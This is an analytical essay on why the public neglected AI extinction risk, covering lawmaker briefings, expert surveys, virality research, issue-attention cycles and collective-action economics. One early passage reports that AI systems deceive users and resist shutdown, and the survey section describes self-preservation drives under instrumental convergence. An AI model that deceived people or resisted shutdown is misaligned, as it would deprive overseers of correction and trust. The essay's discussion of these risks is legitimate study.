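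Some people never get past the first step because the AI they know is unimpressive. One respondent felt the danger could not be close when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. A British parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes" and that the recipes weren't very good.

About 22% of those who disagreed said that AI was not a threat yet. Rethink Priorities notes with some surprise that many of them seemed to think this settled the matter. Anyone who concludes from this that nobody needs to worry today must also assume that AI won't gain dangerous abilities soon, or that people will have time to respond once it does. Few respondents mentioned either assumption.

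The steps about goals and control raise a different problem because they contradict what most people believe about computers. Nearly 9% of those who disagreed said that people would stay in control, often because they thought a machine does only what it is programmed to do. Another 5% said that AI could not cause harm because it was not sentient, clever or independent enough. But developers train AI systems instead of programming their behaviour, and a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to do it.

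Others accept that an AI system might misbehave but expect someone to stop it. One American respondent, who admitted not fully understanding AI, asked why nobody could just shut the computer off. Two respondents pointed out that AI has no body. A British parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company were developing a system with unacceptable risks, its board would step in, since "that is what boards are for".

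Finally, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, although some of them expected it to do lesser harm.

The most common objection, however, was that other problems mattered more, which does not dispute any of the six steps. Of those who disagreed, 36% gave this reason, and many named climate change. A person can follow the whole argument and still put climate change first, so a clearer explanation might not have changed these people's minds. The wording of the statement probably inflated this figure, because it prompts a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. In addition, 8% said both that other problems mattered more and that AI was not a threat yet. Even so, the result suggests that much of the resistance in 2023 came from how people rank dangers rather than from difficulty understanding the argument.

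### Multiplying the steps

Small losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose that 100 people hear a six-step argument, and that 80% of those who have accepted every step so far also accept the next. That leaves 80 people after the first step, 64 after the second, and about 26 after the sixth (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If 90% accepted each step, about 53 would be left at the end (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

This calculation is easy to misuse. The 80% has to be a share of the people who accepted all the earlier steps, but surveys usually measure each belief across everyone. Multiplying those survey figures gives the right answer only if the beliefs are independent, meaning that accepting one step makes a person no more or less likely to accept another. Otherwise, if 80% of the public accepts each of the six steps, the share who accept all six could be as high as 80%, if the same people accept every step, or as low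 as zero, because the six groups of 20% who each reject a step could together include everyone.

Beliefs about AI tend to be correlated. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that AI experts who expect AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tend to think that people can always turn it off and that the risks are overstated. Someone who sees AI as a potential agent will probably accept several steps together, so the share of people who accept the whole argument is probably higher than the product of separate survey figures.

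The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. If a writer splits each of the six steps in two and still assumes 80% acceptance at each step, the share of people who accept the whole argument drops to 7%, although the argument is the same. Shorter steps should be easier to accept, which is why good teachers use them.

Listeners can doubt every step of the argument and still have good reason to be alarmed. Someone who considers each of the six steps 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of the conclusion at about 26%.

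People also believe many things without following the argument for them. Most patients take antibiotics because a doctor tells them to, and few could explain how the drugs work. García Martínez relies on this kind of trust. If she opens a meeting by saying that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker asks how, and she doubts that an adviser from a campaign group has the standing to answer convincingly. So she first hands over the Center for AI Safety's statement and its list of signatories, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She explains how afterwards, when the lawmaker already wants to know why such people are worried.

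Staffers and members of parliament had told her that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had publicly supported ControlAI's campaign statement, which contains the word. By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, the campaign had more than 100 supporters across the UK's parliaments. These are a campaigner's own figures, and lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting on AI are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. The statement also begins by reporting what Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have said about extinction. A lawmaker can sign that part on their authority without being able to defend the six steps.

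Some lawmakers suspect that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment, so trust has limits. But people who trust experts can accept a conclusion without following every step of the argument, which makes inferential distance a weaker explanation of the neglect. Readers of the Center for AI Safety's statement could do this from May 2023 onwards, because well-known experts had signed it. A majority of Americans agreed with the statement when pollsters showed it to them, but public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low.

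### What AI experts knew

People who work on AI need to learn less than the general public to follow the argument, because they already know how developers train these systems. If many of them lacked the basic ideas behind it, everyone else must have had a lot to learn. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning, about one in ten of the 1,090 he emailed. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

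Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. The table leaves out those who said they knew "a little".

| Idea | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
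| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

In the survey, 21% of experts knew of instrumental convergence at least fairly well, though the paper's abstract describes this as the share who had "heard of" it. This is still a large gap in knowledge, because instrumental convergence is the main reason for expecting an AI system with the wrong goals to seek power. Experts interested in AI safety were also more likely to answer the survey, so the idea was probably even less familiar to those who didn't respond.

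However, experts may understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About 40% of the same experts were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a fairly specialised topic in ordinary machine learning. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to what instrumental convergence means, so some of them must have reached that view without knowing its name.

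Among the experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. And 42% said that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about.

Experts who knew the ideas worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI system, compared with 41% of the others. Experts familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to say that future AI would be a tool without its own goals (29% against 41%). They also tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

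Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but the data also fit other explanations. The safety researchers were the least likely to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They also knew the safety terms best, so this small group may account for much of the correlation between knowing the terms and worrying about the risks. Many of them presumably learned the terms because they were already worried. A sceptic could also point out that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did.

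An experiment within the survey came closer to testing whether explanation changes minds. Each participant rated the same nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. The first was an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The second was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning mostly about other technologies. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

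Concern rose slightly after the readings, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect, not even Russell's, which participants rated the most convincing. People who had read Aschenbrenner answered much like those who had read *Wired*.

The test was too small to detect a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and they spent less than five minutes on it. If the argument takes too many steps to convey, a short excerpt would be expected to fail, since it can't supply several missing ideas at once. But it would also be expected to fail if the experts understood the argument and rejected it, as some clearly did. One participant objected that the text simply extended a line on a graph and that trends often level off, an objection that more background would not have answered but a better argument might have.

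### Whether one step is enough

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks the need for many steps is largely imaginary. He argued this in the discussion under *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay urging people who fear advanced AI to consider trying to prevent or delay it. From about 2017, Critch had talked about the danger with Uber drivers, academics and people he met at public events, and found they understood it easily. His version of the argument has one step: things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. People don't need to learn a new concept to follow it, because everybody has been outwitted at some point.

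Critch also asked whether the community around LessWrong, the online forum associated with Yudkowsky, had underestimated outsiders for years. If its members assumed that the public and governments would never understand, they would have had little reason to ask for help and more reason to favour drastic plans of their own.

The polls support Critch to some extent, because majorities worried about losing control of AI and few of those people can have known what instrumental convergence is. If he is right, inferential distance explains little of the neglect, because people understood the danger and still gave it little attention. His own evidence is weaker than the polls, since it consists of friendly conversations in which agreeing was easier than arguing.

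Another participant agreed that the simple argument is intuitive and said that it accounted for much of his own concern. But he thought it left people unprepared for the usual objections: that such AI is more than a lifetime away, that software can't affect the physical world, that other risks are more pressing, or that some simple fix would make AI safe. Answering these objections takes the longer and stranger arguments that Critch wanted to skip. He also pointed out that many people are easily convinced that aliens regularly visit the Earth or that lottery tickets are worth buying. An argument that would persuade people of a false claim about as well can win agreement without giving anyone a sound understanding of the danger.

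On this account, many quick converts change what they say but not what they expect to happen. Others do come to expect trouble, but understand it so poorly that they may make things worse. His example was OpenAI. As he understood it, some of its founders were worried about AI and responded by planning to give the technology to everyone.

Both sides accept that most people can grasp why a smarter machine might be dangerous. They disagree about whether that is enough for people to keep the belief and act on it sensibly. Rethink Priorities' survey gives the reply some support, because many people who agreed with the statement on extinction explained themselves only by repeating that AI was risky. But Rethink Priorities did not analyse these comments formally, and people who fill in a survey box quickly may understand more than they write. García Martínez's experience also suggests that shallow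 agreement limits what people do. She finds that politicians are reluctant to speak about a subject they can't explain in their own words, even if the pitch persuaded them at the time.

An experiment could test the two views against each other. Researchers would give one group Critch's one-sentence argument, a second group all six steps, and a third an equally short argument for something false. A few weeks later they would ask everyone to explain the claim in their own words, present common objections, and invite them to do something that takes time or money, such as writing to a representative. If Critch is right, the one-sentence group should do about as well as the group that learned the full argument. If the reply is right, many people in the one-sentence group will give up the belief at the first objection, or keep it but be unable to distinguish useful safety measures from useless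 ones. If the false argument persuades as many people, then quick agreement with the argument about AI is weak evidence that people understood it.

The distance has shrunk over time, which allows a cruder test. In 2007 Yudkowsky had to ask people to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation, but after November 2022 they could talk to one. By early 2026, García Martínez found that rapid progress and visible harms such as deepfakes were making the issue feel immediate to lawmakers. If distance had been the main obstacle, attention and priority should have grown steadily as it shrank, but both stayed low until the middle of 2026.

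## The view that the message does not spread or last

On this view, the public neglected AI existential risk because the idea has low virality, meaning that too few people who hear it pass it on. A person can accept the argument and never mention it to anyone. If most people do that, a warning reaches only those who saw the original letter or interview, and interest fades when journalists turn to something else. A variant holds that the idea spread but could not keep people's attention for long.

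### What people choose to pass on

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins compared ideas to genes. People copy tunes, jokes and beliefs from one another, often with small changes, and the versions that people remember and repeat most become common. Dawkins called each of these a meme. Some memes spread because they are true or useful, but many spread without being either. His examples include advertising jingles and chain letters that threaten readers with doom unless they send out copies.

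In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) tested whether stories spread partly because of the emotions they provoke. They studied urban legends, which people tell as true, and focused on disgust because few would expect anyone to want to share it.

In their first study, 63 students at Duke University each read some of 112 legends and rated them on scales from 1 to 7. Students were more willing to pass on disgusting stories when the researchers controlled for how plausible and well told the stories were. The coefficient for disgust was 0.27, compared with 0.34 for plausibility and 0.49 for interest. Practical information and moral lessons made no difference, and students were less willing to pass on stories with rich plots (−0.24). The result for disgust is a little fragile, since it did not appear when the analysis included only emotions.

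The second study was an experiment in which Heath and colleagues wrote mild, medium and strong versions of 12 legends and gave them to 42 students. In the mild version of one story, a man smells a dead rat in his soda and doesn't drink the soda. In the medium version he drinks it, and in the strong version he also swallows pieces of the rat. Students were 0.71 points more willing to pass on the strong versions than the mild ones, although they found the strong versions less plausible. They were no more willing to pass on the medium versions than the mild ones. Finally, the researchers counted how many of ten websites about urban legends carried each of 76 disgusting stories. Each additional disgusting element raised a story's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20%.

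Most of this evidence is about what students said they would do. Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, studied what newspaper readers did, using all 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. A program checked the newspaper's list of most e-mailed articles every 15 minutes, and a fifth of the articles made the list. Raters who did not know the hypothesis scored 2,566 of the articles for the emotions they evoked.

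An article that scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above average for anger was 34% more likely to make the list. The increase was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while sadness made an article 16% less likely to make it. These estimates allow for an article's length and position on the page, its author's fame, and how interesting, surprising or useful it was. Anger increased an article's chances as much as an extra 2.9 hours as the site's lead story. Berger and Milkman think that anger, awe and anxiety move people to act, while sadness makes them passive. Disgust had no significant effect, perhaps because the *New York Times* prints so few disgusting articles.

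In one of the small experiments that tested this explanation, 45 people read about an airline whose baggage handlers damaged a band's guitars. Those told that the airline had smashed the guitars and refused to pay rated their willingness to share the story at 5.71 out of 7, compared with 3.37 among those told that it had dented them and would help with the cost.

Neither set of studies concerns AI, and readers who e-mailed articles in 2008 may differ from people who share videos now. But the results don't suggest that a warning of extinction should spread poorly. Such a warning makes people anxious, and anxious readers shared more. It might spread less if it leaves people hopeless, which is closer to sadness, or if they see no practical use for it, since useful articles were also shared more. Most warnings before 2026 also gave people little to be angry about, whereas news reports about Adam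 Raine's death described a victim and a company to blame.

### When an idea grows and when it dies out

A place on the most e-mailed list shows that many readers sent an article to someone. It doesn't show whether the recipients forwarded it, and an idea that spreads by word of mouth depends on this second step.

A simple model shows how the message could fail to spread. Suppose each active believer, someone who accepts the warning and talks about it, tells 20 people. One in ten of them understands it, and 30% of those who understand it tell others. Each active believer then produces 20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.6 new ones. If 1,000 people start, they produce 600 more, who produce 360, then 216, and the total approaches 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2,500. Together they tell 50,000 people, of whom only 5,000 understand.

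Suppose instead that 30% of listeners understand the warning and everything else stays the same. Each active believer then produces 20 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 1.8 new ones. The 1,000 starters produce 1,800 new believers, who produce 3,240 more, and the tenth round alone adds about 357,000. The message spreads only if each active believer produces more than one new one, which in this example requires more than one listener in six to understand. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to work out whether an infection will spread or die out.

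The numbers are invented, and real growth would slow sooner, because friends share many friends and people soon run out of others to tell. Still, the model explains how two warnings that seem almost equally persuasive can reach audiences of very different sizes.

This view differs from the one about inferential distance. If an idea dies out because only a tenth of listeners understand it, the problem is the difficulty of the argument. The view about virality adds something only if people who believe or understand the warning don't pass it on to enough others. Many people might keep quiet about extinction at work or at dinner because it seems gloomy or eccentric, and each person's silence would make the subject seem stranger to everyone else. Polls about concern can't detect this because they don't record whom people have told.

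Newspapers and popular videos can make up for a low multiplier by reaching a huge audience at once. If a million people see a warning and the pessimistic percentages apply, 100,000 understand it and 30,000 start telling others. With a multiplier of 0.6, their number grows to 75,000 and then stops growing. Such an idea can become quite well known, but only while someone keeps broadcasting it, and interest falls after each burst of publicity.

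### What gets lost in retelling

Simplifying the message could help more people understand and repeat it, but each person who repeats it can change it, and people tend to change stories in ways that make them more exciting. During the Detroit race riot of 1943, a rumour spread through white districts that someone had raped a white woman on a bridge. In later versions, the attacker also killed her and then threw her baby into the river. Heath and colleagues, who retell this case, suggest that people who forget the details of a frightening story may fill the gaps with whatever brings back the fear they first felt.

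Someone who half remembers a warning about AI can easily fill the gaps, mostly with ideas from films about killer robots. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) describe a related difficulty in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, which draws on computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and on interviews with 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found that people made sense of AI through a few ready-made frames, such as the passive tool or the humanlike mind, and conclude that this makes nuanced positions hard to promote. The warning about AI fits neither frame well, since it concerns a system that pursues goals but need not feel anything.

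The model can include this drift. Suppose the simple message has a multiplier of 1.8, but half of the people who repeat it turn it into a story about killer robots, which spreads equally well. Each person with the accurate version then passes it on to only 0.9 others on average (1.8 × 0.5), so it slowly dies out while the robot story keeps spreading. The accurate version lasts only if more than about 56% of the people who repeat it get it right (1 ÷ 1.8). Even if 80% do, only about a third of the people who hear of the danger in the fifth round will hear the accurate version (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

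A garbled warning may still be useful. People who fear killer robots might support the same safety laws as people who fear losing control to software, and campaigners for many causes have won with supporters who couldn't have explained the science. But the robot version also gives listeners an easy reason to dismiss the danger. For example, the objection that AI has no body makes sense only if the threat is a physical robot.

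The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 avoided the problem by being a single sentence of 22 words. Journalists could print all of it, so readers saw exactly what the signatories had signed. But it contained no argument, so readers had to guess how AI could kill anyone, and many of them presumably relied on films.

### What the main campaigns reached

Two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute published a letter that, unlike the statement, gave reasons over several paragraphs and called for a specific measure, a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless think the one-sentence statement did more than any other effort of its kind to capture public and media attention.

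This doesn't clearly show that brevity helps a message spread. The statement's signatories included the heads of AI companies, whose warnings about their own products would have been news at any length. The letter had also already drawn attention to the subject. Signature counts show how many people endorsed a text, but they are weak evidence of how many read it and even weaker evidence of how many repeated it to a friend.

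*AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025, was much longer than either. It tells the near future as a story, month by month. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, posted a few weeks later, reports almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of one long interview. The team appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and on the show of the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, so the story reached people with different politics. Other people made internet memes about it.

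This was a remarkable success for a detailed forecast by a small non-profit, but even if every visitor had been a different American adult, fewer than 1 in 200 American adults would have opened the page. Some visitors must also have left after a paragraph. Trippenbach and colleagues include the forecast among the works that briefly won media attention without moving the public to act.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its title works much like a slogan, since people can repeat the main claim without reading the book. But a book can get onto a bestseller list by selling several thousand copies in a week, and nine months after this one came out, hardly any American voters called AI the country's biggest issue.

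Campaigners have measured videos more carefully, because the platforms publish view counts. Mox, which was recruiting 20 people for a paid fellowship in making videos about AI safety, puts the return at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-minute film that cost $25,000 would achieve this if it got 300,000 views averaging 10 minutes each.

At that rate, an hour of video for every adult in the United States would cost about $130 million. The real cost would be much higher, because the first viewers already like the subject or the presenter and are the easiest to find. Reaching people with less interest costs more. Mox was also promoting its own programme, so it had a reason to describe the investment as a bargain.

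A viewer-minute is also a poor measure of influence. An hour watched by someone who already agrees counts as much as an hour that changes a voter's mind, and a misleading clip counts as much as an informative one. An analyst can weight the minutes by the importance of the audience and the accuracy of the message, but the weights are guesses that can change the ranking of the videos. A better measure for this purpose would be how many viewers told someone else about the danger and could still explain it a month later. In the model above, a cheap video with a forgettable message adds viewers without raising the multiplier.

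These measures, all from 2023 to 2025, show that warnings repeatedly reached hundreds of thousands of people or more. They count different things, so they can't be used to tell which format works best. As of August 2026, growth had not continued after the first wave of publicity.

### Fear that spreads but does not last

One objection to this view is that fear spreads easily. In the 1970s and 1980s many Americans came to believe that strangers were hiding razor blades and needles in Halloween sweets. A 1985 ABC News poll found that 60% of parents worried that their children might become victims. The sociologist Joel Best then examined every reported incident since 1958 and found a few minor cuts and many hoaxes. Newspapers helped spread the fear, but no organisation had paid to promote it.

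The polls of 2023 showed that some fear of AI had also spread to many people, so an inability to spread can hardly be the main problem. On this account, people heard the message and then turned their attention to newer worries.

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave the classic description of how this happens. The American economist was writing about pollution, but he thought that many domestic problems go through the same issue-attention cycle, which has five stages:

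1. A problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can soon solve the problem.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Some people become discouraged, others avoid a subject that makes them feel threatened, and others get bored. Meanwhile, a newer issue has reached the second stage.
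5. The problem enters a long twilight in which interest occasionally revives. The agencies and laws that people created at the height of interest usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it seriously hurt only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not exciting in itself or had stopped being so. AI existential risk is an extreme case of the first condition, because it had not hurt anyone before 2026. It also meets the second, since AI companies and their users benefit from the technology. It is less clear whether it meets the third, because the end of the world is an exciting subject at first, but there are few new pictures to show after that.

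The cycle describes journalists and governments in 2023 fairly well. Warnings and a summit produced alarm and promises, and then attention moved to other subjects. The cycle describes the public less well. If people had become alarmed and then bored, searches for "AI extinction" should have risen and fallen, but they stayed low throughout. The public had never paid much attention, so losing interest can't have been the main problem. People may instead have picked up a vague fear from films and headlines that was enough for them to say yes to a pollster but not to look anything up.

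A burst of attention can still achieve something even if interest later declines. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the theory on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or closure of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For instance, two-thirds of the changes in environmental policy came in the 1970s. In five areas that peaked in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

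That figure probably exaggerates the lasting effect. The data for the 1930s begin in 1933 and the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, so the periods after a peak include an unusually long decade and the periods before it include an unusually short one. New agencies are also only an indirect sign of political interest. But the basic finding is plausible. The British government, for example, created an AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year of the Bletchley Park summit, and kept it under a new name after the publicity had faded.

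### Competition for space

Downs mentioned that new issues push out old ones. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) centres its theory on this competition. Newspapers, parliaments and other public arenas have a limited "carrying capacity". A front page has room for only so many stories, and a committee can hold only so many hearings. People who promote a problem have to win space from the promoters of every other problem, and then need fresh drama to keep it. A problem can therefore disappear from the news even if it hasn't shrunk and nobody has decided that it doesn't matter.

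The turnover may have sped up. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019) examined the 50 most popular hashtags on Twitter at any time, drawn from about 43 billion tweets, and found that over the years hashtags shot up more quickly and new ones arrived more often. Hashtags are mostly about sport, entertainment and the day's events, so this is weak evidence about political causes. But faster turnover would hurt a campaign that depends on one big announcement.

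Warnings about AI also had to compete with other news about AI. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to identify and categorize the harms described in 31,252 online articles, which 115 news outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental harms, such as lost jobs, came up most often overall. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also gave these the most space, while right-leaning outlets gave the most to harms from criminals and other malicious users.

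The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, and its categories are too broad to count stories about extinction (misuse, for example, covers both petty fraud and a man-made plague). But it suggests why a huge increase in AI news after ChatGPT could bring little attention to existential risk. Reporters had new layoffs, scams and lawsuits to write about each week, so they had little reason to repeat a warning that had not changed since the previous month.

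### Why agreement may be bad for publicity

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, argues instead that some good causes get no publicity because people don't argue about things they agree on. When they do argue, he says, both sides repeat the claim to their friends. His *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics* (2015) compares two American animal charities. Vegan Outreach makes a reasonable case against factory farming, and most people who hear it agree, but hardly anyone has heard of the group. PETA is universally known because it offends people with stunts, such as offering to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat.

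Publicity of this kind also creates opponents. Alexander suggests that some people resolve to eat more meat to annoy PETA. He makes the same point about the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. It got much more attention than the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York officer had choked a month earlier, and it divided Americans far more. In polls taken before and after the controversy, the share of white Americans who were confident that their local police treated races equally rose from 35% to 52%.

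If he is right, mild agreement kept the idea of AI existential risk from spreading widely. Most Americans agreed with the 2023 statement, and neither left nor right could use the subject to embarrass the other. But researchers and technology enthusiasts argued about it bitterly online, which may be why the idea became well known among them and remained marginal elsewhere.

He chose his examples to make the point, though, and he overstates it when he writes that only controversial things spread. In the *New York Times* data, anger did help articles spread, but awe helped almost as much, and positive articles spread more than negative ones. The search figures from August 2025 are also evidence against his claim, because people searched for news about a teenager's suicide even though hardly anyone disputes that such a death is terrible.

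Acting on his theory would be risky for campaigners. A fight between the parties might get people talking about AI, but it could also persuade half the country that the danger is the other side's propaganda. Advertisers keep products in people's minds without a scandal or a feud by paying to repeat the same message for years. A warning with a multiplier below 1 could last in the same way if somebody were willing to pay to repeat it.

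## The view that money decides which causes get a campaign

On this view, the public heard little about AI existential risk because campaigns cost money, and people with money had no reason to pay for this one, or had a reason to fund the opposing side. Advertisers pay to repeat a message because they expect to earn the money back in sales. A campaign against extinction has nothing to sell, and if it succeeds, everyone survives whether or not they paid for it.

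The view combines two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that AI's gains go largely to the wealthy, who pay to resist limits on it. The second is that people fund lobbying for a cause when its benefits go to a few rich parties, so nobody funds lobbying to prevent extinction, which would benefit everyone. The second claim could be true and the first false, because safety campaigners might struggle to raise money even if no AI company took any interest in politics. Campaigners might also have plenty of money and still lose to an industry that had more.

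### Why large groups fail to organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for why some causes lack backers. He pointed out that an action can be good for a group without being worthwhile for any of its members. Many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would form a group to pursue it.

Suppose a group has n members with equal stakes, and a contribution of c produces a total benefit of B. The group gains whenever B is greater than c, but the contributor receives only B/n, so a selfish member pays only if B/n is greater than c. If a $100 contribution produces $1,000 in benefits for a group of five, the contributor gets $200 back and gains $100. In a group of a thousand, the contributor gets $1 back and loses $99, although the group still gains $900.

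Public goods are benefits that nobody can be excluded from, even if they didn't pay. Each person does best by letting others pay, so the good may never be provided, even though everyone would have gained if everyone had paid. Economists call this a collective action problem.

Small groups find it easier to get members to contribute because each member receives a larger share of the benefit and the others notice who isn't contributing. Sometimes one member gains enough to justify funding the whole effort alone. Large groups usually need what Olson called selective incentives, meaning rewards for people who contribute or penalties for people who don't. Some trade unions made membership a condition of the job, and the American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journal and help with malpractice suits. A group that campaigns against extinction can offer its members friendship and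 a newsletter, but it can't limit survival to people who contribute.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to human extinction in 2002. The forum post *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* quotes his remark that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, which markets may undersupply. The post compares the problem to the overuse of a shared resource, but one commenter thought a lighthouse was a better comparison. Cows use up the grass on a shared pasture, but a ship can steer by a lighthouse without leaving less light for others. The difficulty is getting someone to pay to build the lighthouse. The commenter adds that townspeople and ship owners did pay for many lighthouses, so people sometimes supply a public good voluntarily, though probably less than they would all like.

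### What a letter is worth

A hypothetical law that would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point shows how the incentives differ between a citizen and a company. Economists estimate the value people place on reducing small risks of death from what they pay to avoid them, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. Someone who values their life at $10 million by this measure, a little below the figures that US agencies use, should value the law at 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000.

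People can't buy the law, but they can write to their representative. If one letter raises the chance that the law passes by one in 100 million, the writer's expected return is $100,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or a tenth of a cent. If the letter takes half an hour and the writer's time is worth $20 an hour, it costs $10, which is ten thousand times the expected return.

By contrast, for a company that would lose $10 billion under the law, lowering the chance of passage by one percentage point is worth $100 million. If lobbyists can do that, it makes sense to pay them anything less than that amount.

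The public nevertheless has far more at stake. If each of roughly 340 million Americans valued the law at $100,000, it would be worth $34 trillion to them in total, 3,400 times what the company would lose. Each letter would be worth about $340,000 to the country, but a purely selfish person would not write one.

People are not purely selfish, and even slight altruism changes the result a lot. If the writer cares about every other American a thousandth as much as about themselves, the letter is worth about $340 to them, far more than the $10 it costs. People vote, give blood and donate to famine relief, so this much altruism can't be rare. Free riding (leaving the cost to others) therefore doesn't fully explain why people who feared for human survival did so little about it. Many may have assumed that a letter has no effect at all, since nobody can feel the difference between zero and one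 in 100 million. Scope neglect could also play a part, because the calculation only works for someone whose concern grows with the number of lives at stake.

In principle, a government can weigh the costs and benefits on everyone's behalf. Shulman and Thornley argue that it should, because governments already use cost-benefit analysis and preventing catastrophes passes that test. But if Olson is right, somebody first has to lobby the government to do the analysis, and that lobbying is also a public good.

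### AI safety rules in Wilson's table

In *Political Organizations* (1973) and *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people, who organise easily, or on many, who don't.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: the opponents are organised and the beneficiaries are not, as with car safety rules |
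| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries are organised and the people who pay hardly notice, as with farm subsidies | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, as with state pensions |

A law that makes AI companies test their models, delay a release or stop training puts most of its direct costs on a handful of companies, while everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction. Car safety rules divide costs and benefits in a similar way. The search for dangerous asteroids, which faced no organised opponents, is closer to state pensions, where both the costs and the benefits are spread widely.

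Wilson thought that laws of the entrepreneurial kind could pass. Congress had passed many of them in the 1960s and 1970s, which counted against reading Olson's theory to mean that unorganised majorities always lose. Wilson argued that a skilled campaigner can speak for the majority, usually with help from journalists and a scandal. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused American carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, its president had to apologise before a Senate committee, and Congress passed a car safety law in 1966.

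California came close to repeating this with AI in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill had a campaigner, but no scandal to build support for it. Several academics also opposed it, and Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size instead of by how people used them, so the case wasn't purely a contest between money and the public.

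A rule's place in the table also depends on its details. A licence that only the largest AI companies could afford would protect them from smaller competitors, so they might lobby for it. The public would pay higher prices as a result.

### Who owns the gains

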